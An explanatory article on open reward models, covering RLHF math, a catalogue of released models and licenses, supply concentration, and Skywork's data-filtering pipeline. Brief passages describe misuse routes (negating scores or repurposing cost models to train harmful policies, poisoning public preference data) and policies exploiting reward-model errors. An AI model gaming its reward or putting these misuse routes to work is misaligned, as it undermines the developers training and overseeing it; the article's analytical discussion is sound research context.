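# Open Reward Models: Their Uses in AI Research and Their Potential for Misuse

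## What a reward model is and what publishing one involves

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgment of the response's quality, usually a single number. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human opinion. Asking people to rate every answer a chatbot produces during training would be slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. The approach became prominent with InstructGPT, an OpenAI system from March 2022. Nathan Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes its recipe as the canonical three steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on human comparisons, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. This procedure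 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Since 2024, many companies and research groups have published reward models whose weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) anyone can download. Other researchers use these models to train language models, filter training data, evaluate other models and study what reward models favor. Someone who wants a model to cause harm can use the same weights, and the weights can contain faults that their publishers never noticed. How useful or harmful a published reward model can be depends on what its scores mean and which parts of the work its developer releases.

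### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, with the preferred one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", an annotator might choose two plain sentences about sunlight and reject a correct paragraph on Rayleigh scattering.

The annotator does not have to be a person. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list human rankings, checks against known answers and the judgments of other language models as possible sources of labels. One of the datasets they used to train their own reward models contains about 270,000 pairs labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A reward model trained on those pairs predicts GPT-4o's choices, and it predicts human choices only to the extent that GPT-4o agrees with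 people.

Annotators often supply more than a choice between two responses, but most of the extra information is lost. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When annotators give ratings from 1 to 5, developers commonly keep only which response was preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta used the size of the gap in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

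Developers usually build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to an existing language model, called the base model. This layer turns the base model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. A published reward model is therefore mostly a language model, and a large one. The open models among the top twenty in Malik and colleagues' 2025 ranking have between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

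The rule that connects scores to choices comes from statistics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another equals its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is *e* raised to the power of its score *r*, the probability that a judge prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ on prompt *x* is

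$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5. The probability that the judge prefers the first response is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.5)), or about 0.82.

Training adjusts the weights so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where *c* marks the chosen and *r* the rejected response:

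$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the response that scored 2.0, and 1.70 if the annotator chose the other one. A training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks as the annotator did, by a wide margin, therefore change it very little, while pairs that it ranks the other way change it much more, even if the annotator's label is wrong.

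These formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the difference at 1.5 and the probability at 0.82. Lambert makes this point for a constant added to every score, but the constant could also differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss on any pair, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. So the training objective does not fix the general level of the scores on a given prompt. If a poem scores 2.0 and an answer about taxes scores 0.5, the poem is not necessarily the better piece of work. A rule such as "keep every response above 1.0" may be strict on one prompt and lax on another. The levels might still carry some information, since a single network produces all of them, but the training does not guarantee it.

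Raw scores from two different reward models are even less comparable. To make such a comparison, Malik and colleagues first converted each model's scores into ranks within each prompt. Stretching the scale, unlike shifting it, changes the model's predictions. Scores of 4.0 and 1.0 imply a probability of 0.95 that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

A single number also imposes an order that people's preferences may not have. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, adds that preferences drift while people are labeling and change with context and framing. The Bradley–Terry model treats all such variation as noise around a fixed strength.

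### Choosing with a score and training with it

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

All the candidates answer the same prompt, which is the kind of comparison the reward model was built to make. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 when they tested 113 reward models this way. Best-of-N doesn't change the language model's weights, but it requires generating N responses for every one used. Developers can also save the selected responses and use them as training data, a method known as rejection sampling.

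Reinforcement learning instead builds the preference into the language model, which in this setting is called the policy. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of training, the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the objective as

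$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from the dataset. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To estimate the divergence, developers sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. With enough optimization, the policy can drift to poorly written responses that still score well, a problem called over-optimization.

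This objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and score 2.0 and 0.5, the best policy makes the first about 4.5 times as likely as the second at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the best policy's ratio is about ten trillion, although a training run of limited length can stop far short of that. A constant added to all scores on one prompt cancels out in the rescaling, so here too only differences within a prompt matter.

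### Kinds of reward model

The network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss is a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response once and returns one number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment before giving a score or naming the better response. Any capable chat model can do this with suitable instructions, but Malik and colleagues found that chat models asked to rate responses from 1 to 10 tended to give several of them the same rating.

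Multi-objective reward models return separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and length, which a user can weight to suit the purpose. Process reward models score each step in a chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, so a response can lose points for a faulty step even if its conclusion is sound. A cost model is a reward model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Developers who use one to train a policy try to raise the ordinary reward while keeping the harm score low.

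### What a developer can release

"Publishing a reward model" can mean the release of any of four things: the trained weights, the preference data, the training code, or mere access to scores through an online service. A reward model is open-weight if anyone can download the weights. It is open-source, in the strict sense, only if the data and code are public too. The parts can also carry different licenses. They allow different things:

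| What the developer releases | Training a policy against it | Inspecting it | Modifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to scores | Possible while the provider permits it | Scores only | No |
| Weights | Yes, on the user's own machines | Scores and internal computations | Yes, by further training or direct editing |
| Preference data | After training a new reward model on the data | The choices behind the scores | By changing the data and retraining |
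| Training code | Only with data and a base model | The method | By changing the method and retraining |

The algorithms that train a policy need a score for each response but not the reward model's weights, so access to scores is enough in principle. The obstacle is the number of scores required. One reinforcement learning run that Lambert plots in *Lecture 10* goes through about a million episodes, each of which needs a score, and a provider that supplies the scores can meter, log or refuse the requests. A user who has the weights does not need a provider, and the publisher cannot take the files back.

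Researchers can learn what a reward model favors from its scores, in detail if they make enough queries. They need the weights to find out how the network computes a score, and often the preference data as well to find out why it came to work that way. A preference for long answers, for example, may come from the annotators or from the base model. Making lasting changes to the network also requires the weights, but anyone who receives scores can crudely reverse them by multiplying by −1, then train a policy toward whatever the reward model rates lowest.

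Data and code matter more than the table suggests, because a downloaded reward model may not fit the user's policy. When Malik and colleagues ran PPO with reward models built from a different base model than the policy's, performance dropped sharply, even for reward models near the top of their benchmark. They advise repeating a good reward model's training recipe on one's own base model, which is not possible with the weights alone. Preference data can also be used without a reward model, since direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on the preference pairs.

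### Dual use

In export law, dual use refers to goods with both civilian and military applications, a definition that poorly fits software for scoring chatbot answers. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use for language technology as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful ...". Harm here means negative effects as members of the affected groups perceive them, with particular attention to marginalized groups.

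The definition excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, and tools whose main purpose is already harmful. The paper's example of such a tool is software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Under this definition, someone who takes a cost model built to make chatbots safer and uses it to train a harmful one is engaged in dual use, while a developer whose chatbot picks up a prejudice from a downloaded reward model has a real problem but not one of dual use. Tampering is harder to classify, because a person who slips bad labels into a public dataset means harm but corrupts the product for its honest users instead of reusing it. The definition also doesn't address a misuse's marginal risk, which is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it.

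Kaffee and colleagues based the definition on an online survey of researchers and practitioners in the field from April to June 2022. Of the 48 respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer about preventing misuse of their work, at 31.8%, was that they took no steps at all. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and comes almost entirely from Europe and North America. Some respondents limited access to what they made. Kaffee and colleagues accept this as a way to reduce misuse but warn that it also shuts out legitimate users.

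### Reward models in the training of 2026

Reinforcement learning has grown greatly since InstructGPT, but much of that growth has not used reward models. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant approach for mathematics and logic. A program checks whether the final answer matches the correct one or whether the code passes its tests, and the result is the reward.

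*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible. It explains that a program returns the same score every time with very little compute, and that developers know exactly what they are rewarding. A learned reward model is an approximation, and a policy can exploit its errors.

The change has also affected the use of the KL penalty. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that program-checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimization, and that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models of 2026 trained to use software tools, omit the penalty. The penalty remains the most popular safeguard in RLHF proper, according to the regularization chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

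Developers still use learned rewards for tasks that no program can check. No test suite can grade a condolence letter, a summary suited to its reader or a tactful refusal, and *What Broke & Why* concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made verifiable. For these tasks, developers run many rounds of training in which a reward model or a language-model judge scores new responses, and the scores determine which responses the next version of the policy learns from.

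## The open reward models available at the end of 2026

Most open reward models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files and datasets. The smallest in the table below has 0.6 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. The largest has 550 billion and needs at least eight B200 or sixteen H100 data-center processors, according to its publisher, NVIDIA (2026). Researchers still rely mainly on scalar models from 2024 and 2025, but the main releases of 2026 are generative.

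### The catalogue

Skywork, an AI laboratory of the Chinese company Kunlun, has published the most influential family of open reward models. Skywork (2024) uploaded version 0.2 of its 8B model in October 2024. The training dataset is called 80K, but it has held about 77,000 pairs since Skywork removed 4,957 that overlapped with a benchmark's test prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) added eight models trained on pairs that people and language models had filtered together.

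Several rows of the table cover a whole family of models. The table gives the account name where a developer published under a personal Hugging Face account. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Size (billions of parameters) | Type | Training data | License | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 | Scalar | Skywork 80K v0.2 | Skywork Community | Oct. 2024 |
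| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2 27B | 27 | Scalar | Skywork 80K v0.2 | Skywork Community | 2024 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (eight models) | Skywork | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | 0.6 to 8 | Scalar | 26 million filtered pairs; more for one model | — | 2025 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70 | Scalar | Skywork 80K v0.2 with added labels | — | 2024 |
| QRM | nicolinho | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 8, 27 | Scalar, from a predicted distribution | — | — | By Jan. 2025 |
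| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Scalar, with uncertainty | — | — | By Jan. 2025 |
| GRM | Ray2333 | Gemma 2, Llama 3 and 3.2 | 2, 3, 8 | Scalar | — | — | By Jan. 2025 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | RLHFlow | Llama 3 8B | 8 | Multi-objective | — | — | 2024 |
| InternLM2-Reward | InternLM | InternLM2 | 1.8, 7, 20 | Scalar | Over 2.4 million human and AI pairs (7B) | — | 2024 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | OpenBMB | Mistral 7B | 7 | Scalar | UltraInteract, UltraFeedback, UltraSafety | — | 2024 |
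| RewardBench 2 set (70 checkpoints) | Ai2 | Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 | 8, 70 | Scalar | Tülu 3 preference data, Skywork 80K v0.2 (8B Instruct) | Llama 3.1 (8B Instruct) | 2025 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 | 340 | Multi-objective | HelpSteer2 | — | 2024 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 70 | Scalar | HelpSteer2 | Llama terms | Oct. 2024 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | NVIDIA | Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 49 | Generative | HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA Open Model, Llama 3.3 | June 2025 |
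| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle | NVIDIA | Qwen3 32B | 32 | Generative | HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA Open Model | 2025 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | NVIDIA | Qwen3 8B | 8 | Generative, two turns | — | NVIDIA research and development | Oct. 2025 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM (two versions) | NVIDIA | Qwen3 235B | 235 | Generative | — | Apache 2.0 | Dec. 2025, Mar. 2026 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM | NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | Generative | Updated Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1 | OpenMDW 1.1 | June 2026 |
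| DeepSeek-GRM | DeepSeek | — | 16, 27 | Generative | — | — | By Mar. 2026 (16B) |
| RM-R1 | University of Illinois team | Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | Up to 32 | Generative | — | — | 2025 |
| Skywork-Critic | Skywork | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8, 70 | Generative, pairwise | — | — | 2024 |

Other generative models in circulation include JudgeLRM-7B, FARE-8B and RubricRM-8B, which *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses as open baselines alongside RM-R1 and the 16B version of DeepSeek-GRM. However, a model can appear in a benchmark table without being available to download. Liu and colleagues left gaps in their 2025 results for models that were unreleased at the time, including several for DeepSeek-GRM-27B.

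### How the designs differ

An ordinary scalar model gives no indication of whether a response gained its score through accuracy, tone or length. ArmoRM, from the research group RLHFlow, splits the judgment into parts. As Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, describe it, the model predicts 19 separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A gating network then reads the prompt and sets the weight of each score:

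$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose only correctness and helpfulness carry weight on some prompt. Response A scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for helpfulness, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, A wins by 0.76 to 0.54. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.86 to 0.44. The weights *g* depend on the prompt alone, so they are the same for every response to it. Researchers can read the separate scores to see why one response won. A policy trained on the combined score can still exploit an error in any score that carries a large weight.

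Other developers kept the single number and changed how the model learns it. INF Tech asked GPT-4o how much better the chosen response was in each of Skywork's pairs, and used the answer *m* as a weight in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair with a weight of 2 thus counts twice as much in training as the same pair with a weight of 1. GRM's training also preserves the network's ability to generate text, which is meant to help the scores stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. URM estimates how uncertain a score is, and QRM predicts a distribution of scores before reducing it to a single score.

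These refinements seem to matter less than the data. When Liu and colleagues compared 27B reward models derived from Gemma 2, the plain Skywork v0.2 model had the best average across their benchmarks, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower. They limit this conclusion to the Gemma series. Their own V2 models use the unmodified Bradley–Terry loss.

A language model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with no extra layer. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged, gives the reward that the training implies:

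$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The score measures how much more likely training made the response. The term *c*(*x*), which is constant for each prompt, again drops out of comparisons. Anyone who has both the trained model and its starting point can compute the rest, so the supply of open reward models extends well beyond those released under that name. Such policies are less accurate as reward models, though. In the pool of 27 models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, the best such policy scored about 81 on the original RewardBench, against 95 for the best dedicated reward model.

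Generative reward models also differ in how they judge responses. NVIDIA (2025) built its 49B model to write out its reasoning before giving an integer score. BRRM, an 8B model, works in two turns. According to Featherless' *Qwen3 Nemotron 8B BRRM* (2025), it first selects the aspects of the response that matter most, then evaluates the response again based on those aspects.

NVIDIA's 2026 model reads a conversation and two candidate replies to the last message. It gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first reply is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The ranking scale has no midpoint, so the ranking always favors one reply, even if both receive the same helpfulness score.

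Users can also supply their own principle for judging replies. In NVIDIA's example, someone asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One reply explains that the assistant has no live data, and the other gives the usual range of temperatures. The user's principle is that a reply should acknowledge the lack of live data, which favors the first, although a person packing a suitcase might prefer the second. A developer would normally need new preference pairs and more training to change a scalar model's standard in this way. A user could enter a harmful principle just as easily, though the model might not apply it faithfully.

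This flexibility requires more compute. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgments, each with its own written reasoning, whereas a scalar model scores each response once. This may explain why small scalar models remain popular for filtering large datasets and for training runs that need many scores.

### Cost models, process models and models for other tasks

The best-known open cost models are the Beaver series from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University. The group published them alongside ordinary reward models so that developers could use the two together.

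Open process reward models mostly cover mathematics, where the steps of a solution are easy to separate and check. Alibaba's Qwen team published two in 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at 7B and 72B. NVIDIA also lists reward models for mathematics and their training data, but these models may not score individual steps. Much of the training in mathematics now uses answer-checking programs instead, so process models have a narrower use than their designers may have expected.

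ImageReward (2023) scores how well a generated image matches its prompt and people's preferences. VideoScore (2024) rates generated video on several qualities, including consistency from frame to frame. Open models still judge images much less accurately than people do. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) contains 1,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of four tasks, including image editing and reasoning with images. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, agreed with the experts about 64% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people and 50% for guessing. It is a general vision-language model, not a dedicated reward model.

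Agents, which act over many steps with tools such as a web browser, need a judge that can follow a long record of actions. Web-Shepherd (2025) scores the individual steps of a web-browsing agent, and *E-GenRM* (2026) applies generative reward modeling to shopping agents. Older scalar models perform poorly on some of this work. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues had 19 models judge research reports written by agents. The strongest general language models averaged between 77 and 79, while the best scalar model, one of Ai2's, averaged about 64.

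The general models at the top are far larger than most of the scalar ones, and their broader knowledge probably accounts for much of their lead. The gap does not show that written judgments are better in themselves, since Prometheus, a 7B generative model built for judging, averaged 36, below nearly all the scalar models.

### Licenses

A reward model contains most of its base model, so two sets of license terms often apply to the same file. NVIDIA's 49B model falls under both the NVIDIA Open Model License and Meta's Llama 3.3 Community License. Users of NVIDIA's earlier *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* must accept Meta's license terms and acceptable use policy. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, publishes data and code for its RewardBench 2 models, but its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* puts that model under the Llama 3.1 license, so Meta still sets conditions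 on the weights. PromptLayer's *Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2* lists the Skywork Community License, which Skywork wrote for its v0.2 models.

License terms can vary widely even within one company, and a model's size doesn't predict them. NVIDIA restricts its 8B BRRM to research and development but allows commercial use of its 550B model under the OpenMDW license. The versions built on Alibaba's 235B Qwen3 model carry Apache 2.0, a standard software license that permits modification and sale. A company that picks a reward model by benchmark rank alone could therefore find that it isn't allowed to use the result in a product.

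Preference data have their own licenses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 40,000 human-annotated samples under a Creative Commons license (CC-BY-4.0) that allows any use with attribution. A developer who cannot accept the terms of a Llama-based reward model can use these data to train a new one from a different base. Training a new one also lets the developer match the reward model's lineage to the policy's, as Malik and colleagues advise.

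### Concentration of supply

The models in the table are less varied than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues examined the top 20 models on the original RewardBench in 2025 and found that 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from highly similar data. The shared base was Skywork's 2024 reward model. Their count doesn't separate models with a shared base from models with similar data, and they had a reason to stress how little had changed because they were promoting a new dataset. But other developers' descriptions of their models also suggest limited variety. INF-ORM was trained on Skywork's pairs with extra labels, and Ai2 included the same pairs in the data for its 8B model.

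Skywork-Reward-V2 does not clearly add variety either. Its developers started from the 80K dataset and drew the rest of their data from more than 40 public sources, so the V2 models probably share data with many other reward models.

The base models also come from few developers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines ten open reward models selected for diversity of developer, base model and size. Six are built on models from Meta's Llama 3 series and four on Google's Gemma 2.

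Use is more concentrated still. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded Hugging Face downloads for five prominent models over the 30 days to July 27, 2026:

| Model | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 42,101 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 634 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 437 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 84 |

The Skywork model and ArmoRM, two 8B models from 2024, account for 99% of total downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly and a laboratory may download a model once and use it for months. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that these two models account for much of the use.

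This matters to anyone who treats several reward models as a panel of independent judges. Averaging their verdicts cancels errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ten are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2. A developer who trains a policy against Skywork v0.2 and then checks it with INF-ORM has a similar problem, because INF-ORM may make the same mistakes that the policy learned to exploit in Skywork v0.2.

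Using different training data does not fully solve this, because a reward model also inherits tendencies from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found consistent differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. It also reports that the choice of base explained 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models from the 2025 study ranked possible answers. Because a large share of the variance has other causes, two models with the same base can still disagree in informative ways, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their bases differed.

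A better panel would combine models built on different bases and trained on different data. InternLM2-Reward and Eurus-RM, for example, have different bases from Skywork v0.2 and, going by their developers' descriptions, different main datasets. The panel should also count choices or ranks instead of averaging raw scores. On one test of gender bias, Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured an average score gap of 26.975 for Eurus-RM and 0.002 for ArmoRM. This difference reflects the models' scales, not the strength of their biases, so Eurus-RM's scores would determine nearly every result in a simple average.

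### Which laboratories publish

In 2024, NVIDIA released Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Ai2, the nonprofit behind RewardBench, published 13B reward models with its Tülu 2.5 project. Christian and colleagues were therefore wrong, as worded, when they wrote in their 2025 paper that "no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". They added that the situation had begun to change with RewardBench, which encouraged academic and open-source developers to publish. But the NVIDIA and Ai2 models were already out before January 2025, the date of the leaderboard from which they chose their models. Ai2's larger set of 70 checkpoints came out in 2025, too late to count against the claim.

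An even earlier exception came from OpenAI, where Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released a 1.3B reward model with *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* in 2020. It scored summaries of Reddit posts, so it would be of little use for training a general chatbot.

The claim holds up better when limited to the leading chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the reward models used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Anthropic did publish human preference data in 2022, which other developers have used to train their own reward models. Meta and Google made the base models for many of the reward models in the table, but none of the reward models themselves. In 2025, Liu and colleagues marked J1 and EvalPlanner, two generative judges from Meta researchers, as unreleased.

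NVIDIA now releases more than any of these companies. It used the December 2025 version of its 235B reward model to train Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) describes the March 2026 version, which was used to train the larger Nemotron 3 Super. In June 2026 NVIDIA released its most capable language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the reward model used to train it, so outsiders can examine both. It has also released an earlier version of the preference data and plans to publish the updated one.

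Among Chinese developers, Skywork, InternLM, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published reward models. Of the releases in the table, only NVIDIA's are clearly the reward models that the developer used for its main product. Findings about the popular open models, most of which come from smaller laboratories and university groups, may not apply to the private reward models behind the most widely used chatbots.

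## Filtering data with reward models: Skywork-Reward-V2

Developers can use a reward model to choose training data as well as to train a policy. The reward model scores each example. Developers usually keep single responses that meet a minimum score, and they commonly drop preference pairs in which the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. In 2024, NVIDIA used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to filter the synthetic training data for its Nemotron-4 340B chat model.

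Skywork has documented a much larger case in detail. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues described how they reduced 40 million public preference pairs to the 26 million they used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. They later revised the paper, which the machine-learning conference ICLR lists under a new title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

Skywork calls the 40 million pairs SynPref-40M. More than 99% of them contain a prompt or response written by a language model, and about 73% concern information seeking or coding.

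Merging public preference datasets is not enough to produce a good reward model. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of several dozen popular datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data had an average accuracy of 68.9 across seven reward-model benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. Points in the rest of this section also refer to benchmark averages, which imperfectly predict how well a reward model works in training.

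### Stage 1: human labels and guided language models

Stage 1 covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from Skywork's 80K dataset. Language models first wrote five notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective the choice was, how controversial it was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge this particular pair. Human annotators used the notes to decide which response was better. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult models such as GPT-4o but had to make the decision themselves. Human-verified pairs formed the "gold" set, and pairs labeled by language models formed the "silver" set.

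In each round, the team trained a scalar reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For every gold pair, they recorded the probability *p* that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. They then searched the unverified pool for *k* similar pairs, comparing numerical representations of the prompts and notes:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

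If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.7, the formula yields 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which rounds up to 3 pairs. At 0.95, it retrieves one pair. At 0.5 or below, the model has ranked the pair wrongly or scored it as a tie, and the rule retrieves all 8. A correct prediction retrieves at most 4. New labeling therefore concentrates on the kinds of pairs the current model gets wrong.

Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples of how people had chosen. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, and the team combined each model's answers, then combined the results across models. The team added these labels to the silver set and new human labels to the gold set, then began the next round.

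Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. Liu and colleagues say only that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

### Stage 2: filtering without people

The other 39 million or so pairs went through an automatic filter built on two reward models. The "best" model was the version from Stage 1 that scored highest on the gold set, and it had learned from silver labels. The "gold" model had learned only from pairs that people had verified. A pair kept its original label if the gold model supported that label and either the best model or the language-model judges did too:

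| Gold model | Best model | Language-model judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | Supports it | Not needed | Keep |
| Supports the label | Opposes it | Support it | Keep |
| Supports the label | Opposes it | Oppose it | Discard |
| Opposes the label | Either | Either | Discard |

About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new notes or labels, which saved a large number of calls to language models.

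The process discarded about 14 million pairs, which could still be useful if their labels were backwards. Liu and colleagues therefore tried swapping the chosen and rejected responses, which takes almost no effort. They added the reversed pairs to the training data for only one of the eight V2 models, an experimental version called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M. It scores higher than the main 8B model, but they recommend it only for research or non-production use.

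### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of the process mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Many of these used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs failed to improve on the model trained on the starting data. The results by round show how much the filtering and the human labels added:

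| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models only, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.5 |

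By round 8, reversing discarded pairs added 4 points with human guidance and only 0.3 without it. This makes sense because reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong. If nearly half of the labels a filter rejects are correct, reversing them all produces labels that are little better than random.

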